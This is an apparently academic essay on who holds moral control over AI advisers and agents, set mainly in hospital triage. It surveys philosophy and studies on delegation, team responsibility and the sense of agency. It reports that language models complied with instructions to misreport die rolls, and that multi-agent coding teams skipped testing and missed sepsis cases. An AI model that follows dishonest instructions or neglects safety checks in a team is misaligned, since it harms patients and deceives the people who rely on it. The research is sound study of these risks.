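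Fischer gives some support for this when he describes recognition as the ability to recognise the reasons that exist. But he also says that it would count against a theory of responsibility if the theory depended on a particular view of what reasons are, or even of their content. The case of the agoraphobic doesn't require such a view, because this person fails by their own standards, as does an addict who wishes the craving would go away.

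This suggests a more plausible version of the motivating reading, on which the machine should track what a person judges best on reflection and ignore passing impulses. Van den Bosch and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they write of a person's own values. This version handles the case of the reluctant addict, but not that of people whose considered judgement is bad.

### The prejudiced doctor

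In one hypothetical case, a doctor sincerely believes, after reflection, that patients born abroad should wait until everyone else has a bed. The doctor's AI adviser learns this rule and applies it without error. If the doctor came to think that birthplace should count for less, the rankings would change at once, so the system tracks the doctor's reasons. The doctor also knows how the adviser works and that others will blame them for what it does, so the tracing condition holds too. On the motivating reading, this doctor has full moral control.

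Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. They imagine a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, because it will bring a military advantage. The system tracks the commander's bad reasons, and the commander is clearly culpable. In their view, meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

This is a reasonable answer about blame, because it would be harder to hold the doctor responsible for the adviser's rankings if the doctor did not control it. But it also means that a hospital can't treat more moral control as an improvement without asking who is getting it. An engineer told to maximise moral control would have to serve the prejudiced doctor as well as any other.

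Kozlovski finds that intuitions about bad reasons differ from case to case. A self-driving car should obviously refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But Kozlovski doubts that it should refuse to drive a gambling addict to the casino to gamble away a child's college fund, even though this is a terrible decision. Harm to others can't fully explain the difference, since the child loses more than the neighbour does. It may matter that the car would do the damage itself in the first case and only provide transport in the second. An adviser that ranks patients by birthplace is much more like the car that runs over the flower bed.

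Todd and Tognazzini raise a different problem, using the example of a man called Tony who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he can't see that yours is. He still meets the definition of guidance control, because he recognises many other reasons and can act on them. Todd and Tognazzini think it unfair to blame him, since he could not have recognised the reason against what he did. Fischer and Ravizza might reply that such a strange blind spot makes the pattern of his recognition impossible to understand. But then he would also not be responsible for slapping another person, Jessica, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to. Todd and Tognazzini propose to repair the theory by requiring that a person be able to recognise the actual reason against the act.

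Under this repair, a triage doctor who sees that foreign-born patients' suffering matters, but ignores it, has guidance control, while one who is unable to see that it matters does not. Awkwardly, the more deeply prejudiced doctor then has less control and is perhaps less to blame. The comparison with Tony is not exact, though, because Todd and Tognazzini stipulate that he doesn't act on any morally reprehensible reason. The prejudiced doctor does, which may be enough for blame.

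The repair is more useful for detecting when a machine has kept someone from recognising a moral reason. For example, if an AI adviser's screen leaves out one group's pain scores, a decent physician may be unable to recognise the reason that should have changed the decision.

### Good reasons hold for everyone

On the normative reading, the prejudiced doctor's adviser fails the tracking condition because it responds to birthplace and neglects reasons that matter. An adviser that ignored the doctor and ranked the patients as they should be ranked would track the good reasons, but it's hard to see why this should count as the doctor's control.

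Veluwenkamp's version of the problem uses the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, my reason is agent-relative, and a stranger doesn't share it. The happiness my visit would bring is an agent-neutral reason, which anyone who could bring about as much happiness also has. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. For them, if the years of life at stake are a reason for the physician to choose the younger patient, they are equally a reason for the programmer and the hospital's manager.

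According to this argument, meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system does harm. Tracking plays a large part in this because the framework's defenders treat the people whose reasons the system tracks as the people in control. But if all good reasons are agent-neutral, a system that tracks the physician's reasons also tracks everyone else's, so tracking can't single anyone out. The framework, as its defenders first presented it, is therefore incompatible with utilitarianism and many related theories. This is a serious drawback in medicine, where saving the most lives or years of life is a common aim.

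One could object that some reasons do belong to particular people. A physician who has promised to stay with a frightened patient has a reason to stay that a colleague lacks. But such reasons will rarely determine which of two strangers should get a bed.

Another possible answer starts from cases in which good reasons do not settle the choice. Joseph Raz, whom Kozlovski follows here, thought that reason usually permits several options and requires none of them. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better but that they are not exactly equal. According to Ruth Chang, such a person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. Kozlovski treats these cases as a gap in the theory of tracking, since a system that weighed every good reason correctly would still need some way to choose. If the choice between the fit older patient and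 the unfit younger one is such a case, the physician's commitment could fill the gap. Good reasons would rule out the prejudiced doctor's ranking, and personal values would decide among the remaining options.

Chang's account is hard to apply to the physician because it describes how people shape their own lives. The clarinettist has to live with the choice of career, but the physician's choice affects whether patients live or die, and those patients might well prefer a lottery.

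### Leaving responsibility to tracing

Veluwenkamp describes three possible solutions. Defenders of the framework could deny that good reasons are agent-neutral. They could instead rely on motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would then need a new justification, because theories of individual responsibility would no longer support their view. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. The system would have to respond to the relevant good reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible for it.

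This avoids the conflict with utilitarianism, and it would suit a court or an accident inquiry. It is less helpful for moral control, because a person can understand a system and accept responsibility for it without influencing its values. Suppose a national health service sets how much weight age gets relative to fitness, and a physician who knows this signs off on the rankings. Tracing leads to the physician, among others, but the health service's values determine who gets the bed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to find people who can take active steps to prevent bad outcomes, but someone who can stop a terrible ranking may have no say in the ordinary ones.

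In practice, whether anyone meets the tracing condition can also depend on whether they can see the reasons for the machine's advice. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel manager whose company gives him an AI system to help with hiring. The system is biased against Black women, and on its advice he rejects an applicant named April. Because the system is officially accredited and gives no reasons, he justifiably believes that it is sound. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert isn't to blame for the discrimination, can't explain it, and hasn't revealed any prejudice of his own. If the system had shown him why it advised rejecting April, he would have been in a position to answer for the decision.

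Although Herbert is innocent, April may still have someone to blame. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that when a machine does harm, either no one deserves blame or it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators and others. They think the real problem is whether people build machines whose risks are morally acceptable. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept defective and divides it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Both proposals separate blame from control. But neither identifies the person whose values the team acted on, because a regulator who deserves blame for an unsafe adviser may have had no view on which patient should come first.

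### What a researcher would have to measure

The two readings can rank the same machines in opposite order. A test might use 20 pairs of patients, with the doctor's prejudice changing the choice in six pairs and the doctor's values otherwise sound. The obedient adviser's recommendations would match the doctor's own values in all 20 pairs and sound values in 14. The recommendations of an adviser that ignores birthplace would match sound values in all 20 and the doctor's own in 14. A researcher who uses the doctor's own values as the standard will conclude that the obedient adviser gives the doctor more moral control, while one who accepts only values that survive criticism will conclude that it gives the doctor less.

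On the motivating reading, the researcher has to find out what the doctor values, which is already hard, and then show that the team's decisions don't match those values only by luck, as the Wimbledon viewer's belief matched the facts. A useful test would be to have doctors with different values work with the same adviser on the same patients. If their teams all choose the same patients even when the doctors' values would lead to different choices, the teams are not tracking those values. The researcher should also change something irrelevant, such as the order in which the patients are listed, and check that the decisions stay the same.

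The normative reading also requires a way to decide which values are sound. The researcher could give the doctor the relevant facts, point out inconsistencies, and ask for a justification that the patients who lose out might accept. This would remove some prejudices. A doctor who puts foreign-born patients last because they seem less likely to survive may stop doing so if the survival figures show otherwise. But a doctor who thinks that these patients simply matter less could know all the facts and be consistent. The researcher has to make a moral judgement to reject that view. Few would object to this judgement, but there would be no such agreement about whether years of life matter more than order of arrival.

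Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, connect the two readings by holding that normative reasons depend on what people would want under ideal conditions. If they are right, the values that a person still holds after criticism are evidence of good reasons as well as of what that person really thinks. But no experiment can provide ideal conditions, and philosophers disagree about whether everyone would want the same things under them.

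A researcher can avoid much of this trouble by recording separately whose values the team's decisions vary with and whether those values are defensible. A low score on a single measure of agreement with sound values could mean that the AI adviser's recommendations don't reflect the values of a physician whose values are sound, or that they do reflect the values of one whose values are not. In the first case, the hospital would need to change the adviser. In the second, giving the physician more control would make matters worse.

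## Who exercises moral control when decisions are shared or delegated?

Comparing a team's decisions with someone's values only works if the researcher has picked the right person. In the triage case, that person could be the physician at the bedside, or the same physician a week earlier, writing instructions for an AI agent that will work alone. Some writers would credit the physician and the adviser as a team. Others look to the hospital that bought the adviser and chose its settings. These writers disagree partly because they are considering different kinds of machines.

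### Keeping machines out of moral decisions

The simplest answer is that people make all the moral decisions and machines make none, as van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) hold in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as physical safety, privacy or freedom. Doing nothing or leaving the choice to someone else can also be a moral decision. A machine may still find its own way across a field or carry out a moral decision that a person has already made.

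A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits a ship, because people chose the target before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship works from a less precise description of its target. An unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat has even more freedom to interpret its orders. Van Diggelen and colleagues see a spectrum with no clear boundary, so experts have to judge whether a machine has some of this freedom.

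The best argument for this answer is that small changes in context can change what is right. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe Taliban fighters shooting at American soldiers from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers can shell the building, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. The law of war requires them to spare civilians and keep collateral harm proportionate, but that doesn't settle much when they don't know who is inside. The decision therefore requires judgment, and the person who makes it should be someone who can be held accountable for the result.

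This arrangement can easily fail when an instruction is vague. Suppose a physician tells an agent to give the bed to whoever needs it most. That could mean the patient who will die soonest without the bed or the patient who would gain most from having it. The agent has to choose one meaning before it can rank the patients, and the two meanings often favour different people. So the agent makes a moral decision, even if the physician believes the instruction already contained it. If the physician had instead asked for the patient with the lowest chance of surviving without intensive care, the agent would only have had to carry out the physician's decision.

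One way to find the boundary is to ask whether two agents could faithfully follow the same instruction and still treat people differently in ways that matter morally. Two triage agents that interpret "need" differently will save different patients, whereas two torpedoes may take different routes to the same ship without any moral difference.

The main objection is that the definition covers too much. Van Diggelen and colleagues count decisions whose effects occur further down the chain, and they rule out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. They also note that software which merely sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may lead someone else to open fire. Taken literally, this rule would require a hospital to switch off a machine adviser that estimates survival chances. A weaker rule, under which machines supply facts and people settle questions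 of value, would be more practical, but someone would have to separate facts from values, and a recommendation usually mixes them.

### Instructions given in advance

People can also make moral decisions early, before the machine starts. This gives them more time to think, though they know less about the situation. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) gives the example of a person who sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, on a route that avoids the sacred buildings. The person has made the moral decision and the drone carries it out. But if the drone comes across a funeral procession that the person did not foresee, the person may have lost control.

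How much foresight this takes depends on the machine. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles for up to two hours looking for a radar with a particular signature and then attacks it, so its operator needs to think only two hours ahead. An operator who gives a machine a goal instead of a plan must also understand how it turns goals into actions. The 2025 paper uses the example of the film *Slaughterbots*, in which tiny drones hunt people from a photograph of a face. An operator would have to know what such a drone does when its target is in a crowd, or when a stranger looks similar. According to the paper, an operator is unlikely to know this, and foreseeing how a machine would carry out an order such as "win the battle" is even harder.

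Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, is more confident that people can exercise control in advance. Wood borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. Wood argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night when farmers are at home. Wood calls such a weapon a will-extending system, because people decide what they want and the machine carries it out beyond their reach.

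Wood contrasts this with will-offloading systems, to which people hand over the willing itself. The typical example is software that recommends targets. It can't fire, but it makes its recommendation before the person has formed a view, and someone who trusts it more than themselves will tend to go along. On this account, a physician who approves every recommendation at the bedside may have less control than one who wrote careful rules in advance and was absent when they were applied. Wood does not claim that all advisory systems have this effect, since design and training make a difference, and describes the distinction as a first look. Wood also assumes that people act in good faith and excludes machines that keep learning after deployment.

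However, extending someone's will is not enough for moral control. Wood imagines an office thermostat that keeps the room comfortable for its owner. When a colleague with a medical condition visits, the owner forgets to adjust the setting, and the room is too cold for the colleague. Wood says that the owner controlled the thermostat throughout and neglected a duty. This is plausible as a judgment about blame, but the owner cared about the colleague, and that concern had no effect on the temperature. A person who instructs a machine in advance has moral control only over the things they thought of or told it to ask about.

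### Learning from what the agent did

An AI agent that takes hundreds of small steps makes this problem worse, because nobody can anticipate every situation it will face. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for people to improve their instructions as they go. Its example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Checking every item would defeat the purpose of having the secretary.

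Instead, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. In it, she states what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't settle a matter, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agent then works alone. Afterwards she reviews what it did, looks for patterns, and revises the agenda. For instance, each refusal of a meeting may have been reasonable, but over a week the agent may have turned away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares about supervising students but had never thought to include that in the agenda.

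This improves on control that depends on complete instructions. Veluwenkamp worries that good reasons belong to everyone, so a system that tracks them can't show who is in control. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons in the agenda apply to the supervisor through her roles, both as a supervisor and as a member of an institution. This reply works better for responsibility than for moral control, since anyone else in her job would have the same reasons. Her own values matter more where they differ from what the job requires. Baum and colleagues mention someone who is stricter about confidentiality than her institution requires and has to choose which standard to write into the agenda. If her employer makes that choice, she is still responsible but has less moral control.

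Baum and colleagues accept that agendas and inspection records can satisfy a regulator without changing how the system behaves. In medicine, inspection also comes after the harm. A physician who discovers a bad pattern in last week's triage can't put things right for the patients the way the head of the group can apologise to a student and find another hour. Baum and colleagues also suggest trying out a draft agenda on simulated cases, which would catch some of these mistakes. They think people should put off using a system that can't be overseen properly.

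### What people ask machines to do

Control in advance also depends on people giving a machine the same values they would act on themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that people often don't. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them, and the researchers randomly assigned how they instructed the machine.

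| Who reported | What the participant specified | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | What to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | One of three sets of examples: honest, partly dishonest, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

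In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were nearly the same among the roughly half who did. The first study assigned people to groups at random, so it is unlikely that the dial group simply had more dishonest people in it. Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid lying partly to avoid seeing themselves as liars, and someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state a false number.

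The 15 per cent figure slightly exaggerates the difference, because any setting below full accuracy counted as cheating, even the one next to it, whereas people who reported for themselves had to enter false numbers to count as cheating. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead. The stakes were only a few cents, and it is uncertain how far the result applies to a hospital, where a manager might set a dial between "patient benefit" and "throughput".

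The machine earned these participants money, as they wished. But most people like them were honest when they had to enter the numbers themselves, so the dial probably let many of them avoid a value they would otherwise have acted on. If moral control means making the team act on one's moral values, a vague goal can weaken it even when the machine obeys perfectly. Exact rules preserved much more honesty, though still less than doing the task oneself, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

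In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. When instructed to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent. Across this task and a later one about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests, even though refusing cost them money. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often.

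A subordinate who refuses adds a second moral judgement to the decision. Replacing that person with an obedient machine gives more control to whoever writes the instructions. This is welcome if the writer is a kind physician but dangerous if it is the prejudiced doctor.

### The team as a whole

Moral control may lie with the group rather than with any one person. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that do not simply copy those of its members. Suppose a physician, a nurse and an AI adviser give a patient a bed only if treatment is likely to work and the need is urgent. The physician thinks both conditions hold. The nurse thinks only that treatment is likely to work, and the AI adviser rates only the need as urgent. If the team votes on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the patient gets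 the bed, even though a direct vote on whether to give the patient the bed would fail by two to one.

A team that votes on the conditions therefore reaches a decision that most of its members would reject, and it seems natural to call this the team's own judgement. List and Pettit think that such a group can be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge it and controls the result. The objection is that the voting procedure determined who got the bed, so whoever chose the procedure may have had more influence than anyone who voted.

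*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) bases its shared view of agency on the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her six seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her and was designed to suppress emergency braking unless the safety driver stepped in. The driver wasn't paying enough attention. A machine can see better in the dark than a person, but a person understands what it means that someone is pushing a bicycle across the road. Parks argues that a team has shared autonomy only when it combines the machine's abilities with human attention and when someone can answer to the people affected.

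Parks compares a good AI system to a prosthesis, which is valuable because it restores a person's agency, and thinks a system oversteps when it claims the authority to replace human care. This ideal is attractive, but it leaves the person in control, since an artificial leg has no share in deciding where its user walks.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on what happens to responsibility inside a team. Its teams consist entirely of AI agents, so the results are not direct evidence about people. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging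 one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

No software could meet both goals. Twenty-eight of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost $1,445 per patient. The people who set the task had deliberately left open how many deaths to accept in order to save money, so the agents had to decide.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared each team with a single agent that ran on the same model and had the same two goals. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. So dividing the work could greatly change how the software traded lives against money, even when the goals stayed the same.

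The likely cause is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage disappeared. The explanation fits their second task, a news recommender, less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on that task, 3 points.

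The obvious remedies, such as having agents review each other's work, letting them talk in a group chat, or telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety, were mostly unreliable. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All the models came from Anthropic, and the teams were judged against what a single agent did, which may not be what any hospital would want. Still, the result is evidence against treating the team as the holder of moral control. It suggests that sharing responsibility equally can leave nobody exercising it, and that a mixed team of people and machines would benefit from naming one person with real authority.

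### Could an AI system have a share?

The claim that the team exercises moral control would be more convincing if the machine contributed moral judgement of its own. In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) propose how researchers might test for this in language models. They distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). If a model's training data covers most of the internet, it includes the standard test questions and expert commentary on them, so the model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

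They recommend new, deliberately awkward questions, each asked in many versions. Some changes should affect the answer, such as learning that a lie to one's spouse protects a surprise party, but others should not, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday. Models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when only the format changed, from multiple choice to a brief open reply. Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026) that a system that doesn't respond to the relevant reasons lacks competence. May doesn't think current systems have this competence, though future ones might.

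The evidence is mixed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models can identify what matters morally, weigh it, and notice when they need more information. According to Baum and colleagues' summary, the models did well on tidy ethical vignettes but struggled when irrelevant detail surrounded the moral features. Cases on a ward come with plenty of such detail. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) replies that such studies underestimate the models. When frontier models wrote marking schemes for analyses of moral cases, they included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in human-written schemes. That is impressive, but a system could list all the right considerations and still decide on some other basis.

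It is also unclear how much competence a system would need to share in moral control. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes competence in a strong sense, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and finds that current models lack competence in that sense. Sharing control may not require all of that, but the system would at least need to notice moral reasons that nobody has pointed out, keep to its judgement when only irrelevant details change, and have enough say for that judgement to affect the decision.

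To exercise moral control, an AI would also need a moral view that doesn't change with every user. Language models can argue from many incompatible moral positions, and in *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) call for tests of how well people can steer them towards different ethical frameworks. A physician who wants to exercise moral control through an AI needs it to be easy to steer. But an AI that anyone can steer to any position contributes no judgement of its own, so giving the AI more moral control will usually leave the physician with less.

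In their delegation experiments, Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the instructions to see whether models from 2023 and 2024 would stop cheating. The most effective warning expressly forbade misreporting the die rolls. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on any model except GPT-4. The other models may not have understood why dishonesty is wrong, since someone who did would hardly need a separate rule about die rolls.

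### The organisation behind the team

By the time a physician chooses between two patients, other people have decided how many beds there are, which adviser to buy and how much weight the adviser gives to age. Similarly, Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the military use of a weapon into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. Each order refines or redirects an earlier one, and Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that there is no single moral decision maker. The best argument for looking to the organisation is that the early choices often matter more than the last one. In the sepsis task, for example, whoever set two incompatible goals had already made some deaths more likely.

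The main objection is that an organisation's decision may not reflect anyone's moral judgement. Suppose a hospital's purchasing department chooses an adviser on price, the lawyers approve it because it lowers the risk of lawsuits, and the ward manager likes it because it is quick. Together they have adopted a policy on who lives that perhaps none of them would defend. Philosophers call the difficulty of finding a responsible person in such cases the problem of many hands. Baum and colleagues reply that several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. But all three could owe the patients an explanation even if none of their values shaped the decision.

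Asking whose change of mind would have changed the outcome, and for which patients, helps identify who has moral control. If a committee sets how much weight the adviser gives to age and the physician can override the adviser, the physician's change of mind may save one patient, while the committee's may affect hundreds over a year. Both have some moral control, but over different decisions. An experiment that varies only the physician's values can't detect the committee's control, because the committee's choices stay the same in every trial.

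## Does feeling in control or responsible show that one is?

The simplest way to find out whether a physician controls a triage team is to ask the physician. Researchers usually do this with a questionnaire after the task, in which participants rate how much they agree with statements about their control or responsibility. The ratings are harder to interpret than to collect, because four things tend to get mixed up.

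Felt control is a person's sense of steering what happens, which Van den Bosch and colleagues call subjective control. Felt responsibility is the belief that one has to answer for the outcome. Blame comes from other people. Actual influence is how far the outcome depended on what the person decided. A physician who doesn't know that someone has disconnected the override button may feel in control, accept responsibility and take the blame from a patient's family without having any influence. A committee member who set the adviser's weight for age two years earlier may have had much influence over the same patient's outcome but feel neither control nor responsibility. Moral control requires actual influence that comes from the person's values.

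### Asking the overseer

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when a support system narrows their options. The 274 participants oversaw a delivery drone in ten short videos. In each, the drone ran into trouble such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one to choose from, and for nine rounds these included a safe action.

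In the tenth round the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those with one action felt less responsible than the other groups, and felt that they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. But the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed much the same across the groups. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that ratings of the AI system's responsibility did not change, but in their results they report a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

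Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so participants in every group had no actual influence over it. Their ratings depended instead on whether they had a choice, and two actions were enough for that. Anyone who agreed with the statement was mistaken, because it was about this crash. The mistake was understandable, since participants didn't know that the last round was rigged, and in the earlier rounds those with several actions had decided whether the drone survived.

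Faas and colleagues worry that designers could exploit this with pseudo-choices. A triage screen might show the recommended patient next to one whom no physician would pick, and the physician might then feel as responsible as someone with real alternatives. The experiment did not test such a screen, but it provides some evidence that people recognise the crudest pseudo-choices. Participants with one action could always reject it, although that would not have saved the drone, and they still felt less responsible than the other participants. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

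Interviews let people explain themselves, but they have a similar problem. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral choices, participants who had seen an AI model's reasoning described it as a guide towards the "correct" answer. They did not feel that following it had reduced their agency. A participant in another group called themselves "unquestionably superior" to the AI.

People may well underestimate how much AI advice affects their moral choices. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that AI advice changed people's choices in moral dilemmas about as much as human advice did. In the first study, advice to respect moral rules reliably moved people towards doing so, while advice to do the most good had little effect.

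Still, the people who felt no loss of agency may have been right. If the AI gave a reason and they found it convincing, their own judgement shaped the choice, as it would after a conversation with a colleague. But they might instead have gone along with the AI and adopted its reason afterwards. People would give the same interview answers in either case, so researchers would have to look at what they did when the AI gave a bad reason.

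### Measuring the feeling without asking

*Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* raises the risk that people asked explicitly about their feeling of agency may also give the answers they think a researcher wants. Psychologists have therefore looked for signs of the feeling that are harder to fake. The most widely used is intentional binding, the tendency to experience a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

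*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure, which uses a clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. Participants press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was when they pressed. Separately, they hear a tone and report where the hand was when it sounded. These reports are the baselines. Then the key press causes the tone, and participants again report the time of one or the other. If the tone follows the press by 250 milliseconds, a participant might place the press 15 milliseconds later than in the baseline and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, so the perceived gap shrinks by 60 milliseconds. Researchers treat this shrinkage as a measure of the sense of agency, the experience of causing something through one's own action. A quicker version drops the clock and asks participants to estimate the gap directly.

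*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used the quicker version to study delegation. In the second experiment, 47 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds they pressed an arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved that way. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

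Participants showed binding between their key press and the computer's voice, but no significant binding between the voice and the ghost's movement. So by this measure they felt agency over the computer's response to their instruction but not over the outcome. When Didion and colleagues asked them outright, however, those who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused the movement, and those who had pressed the space bar mostly said they had not.

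In this experiment, participants' explicit answers reflected their influence much better than binding did. Participants who chose the direction determined whether they won points, and participants who pressed the space bar left it to chance, yet Didion and colleagues found no significant difference in binding between the two. With so few participants, they could have missed a small difference. But a measure of moral control would at least have to distinguish outcomes chosen by a person from outcomes chosen by a random number generator.

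Researchers also disagree about what binding measures. The evidence that it measures agency comes from involuntary movements. According to *Beyond the "urge to move"*, binding disappears when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes someone's finger press the key. Critics think that people infer that one event caused another, and that events seem closer together when people take them to be cause and effect. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the earlier studies had methodological flaws and that later ones found comparable binding without any intended action. This view explains the magnetic pulse result equally well, because a person whose finger twitches has little reason to think that they caused the tone. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* also describes binding as occurring wherever people link a cause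 with an effect.

If the critics are right, binding could still show that a physician believes the button did something, but it would be little evidence of whether the physician meant to bring about the result, and no evidence of why. Binding also varies with things other than control. *It's Not My Fault* reports weaker binding when an action led to a bad outcome, such as losing money. A physician whose patient died might therefore show less binding than one whose patient lived, even though both made the same decision in the same way.

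Researchers have also used binding in moral tasks. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, military officer cadets decided whether to obey an experimenter's orders, which determined whether a victim received an electric shock to the hand. A tone sounded with the outcome, 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the key press, and the cadets estimated the delay. This works because a shock can follow a key press within a second, whereas a patient who loses an intensive-care bed may die three days later. In triage, binding could at most measure how the physician experiences the click and the confirmation message.

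### Taking the blame

Other people's judgements are no more reliable as evidence of control. In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open, and water drained from the reactor. The control room had no gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

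Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses this accident to illustrate the moral crumple zone, her term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. That person protects the system and the people behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. At Three Mile Island, managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that hid what the operators needed to know.

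The operators did have a large causal influence, since the pumps would have kept running if the operators had left them alone. But a misleading reading left them without the information they needed, so their effort to protect the reactor helped to destroy it. A person can therefore end up in the crumple zone either by having no real power over the outcome or by having power without the knowledge to use it well. Moral control is missing in both cases, but a test that measured only causal influence would miss the second.

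Several experiments suggest that observers readily blame people for AI mistakes they could not prevent. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistake if the machine has a manual mode, even when the person had no time to switch to it. People also prefer machines with a manual mode, even when it costs more and the AI is more efficient. A physician might therefore ask for an override button, never have a chance to use it, and be blamed more because it was there.

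Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied drivers who must take over when a car's automation fails. According to TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash.

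*Blame in triage.* Two experiments for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology come closest to the hospital case. For *In the loop, out of sync*, participants read about Astra, an AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who died as a result. They rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

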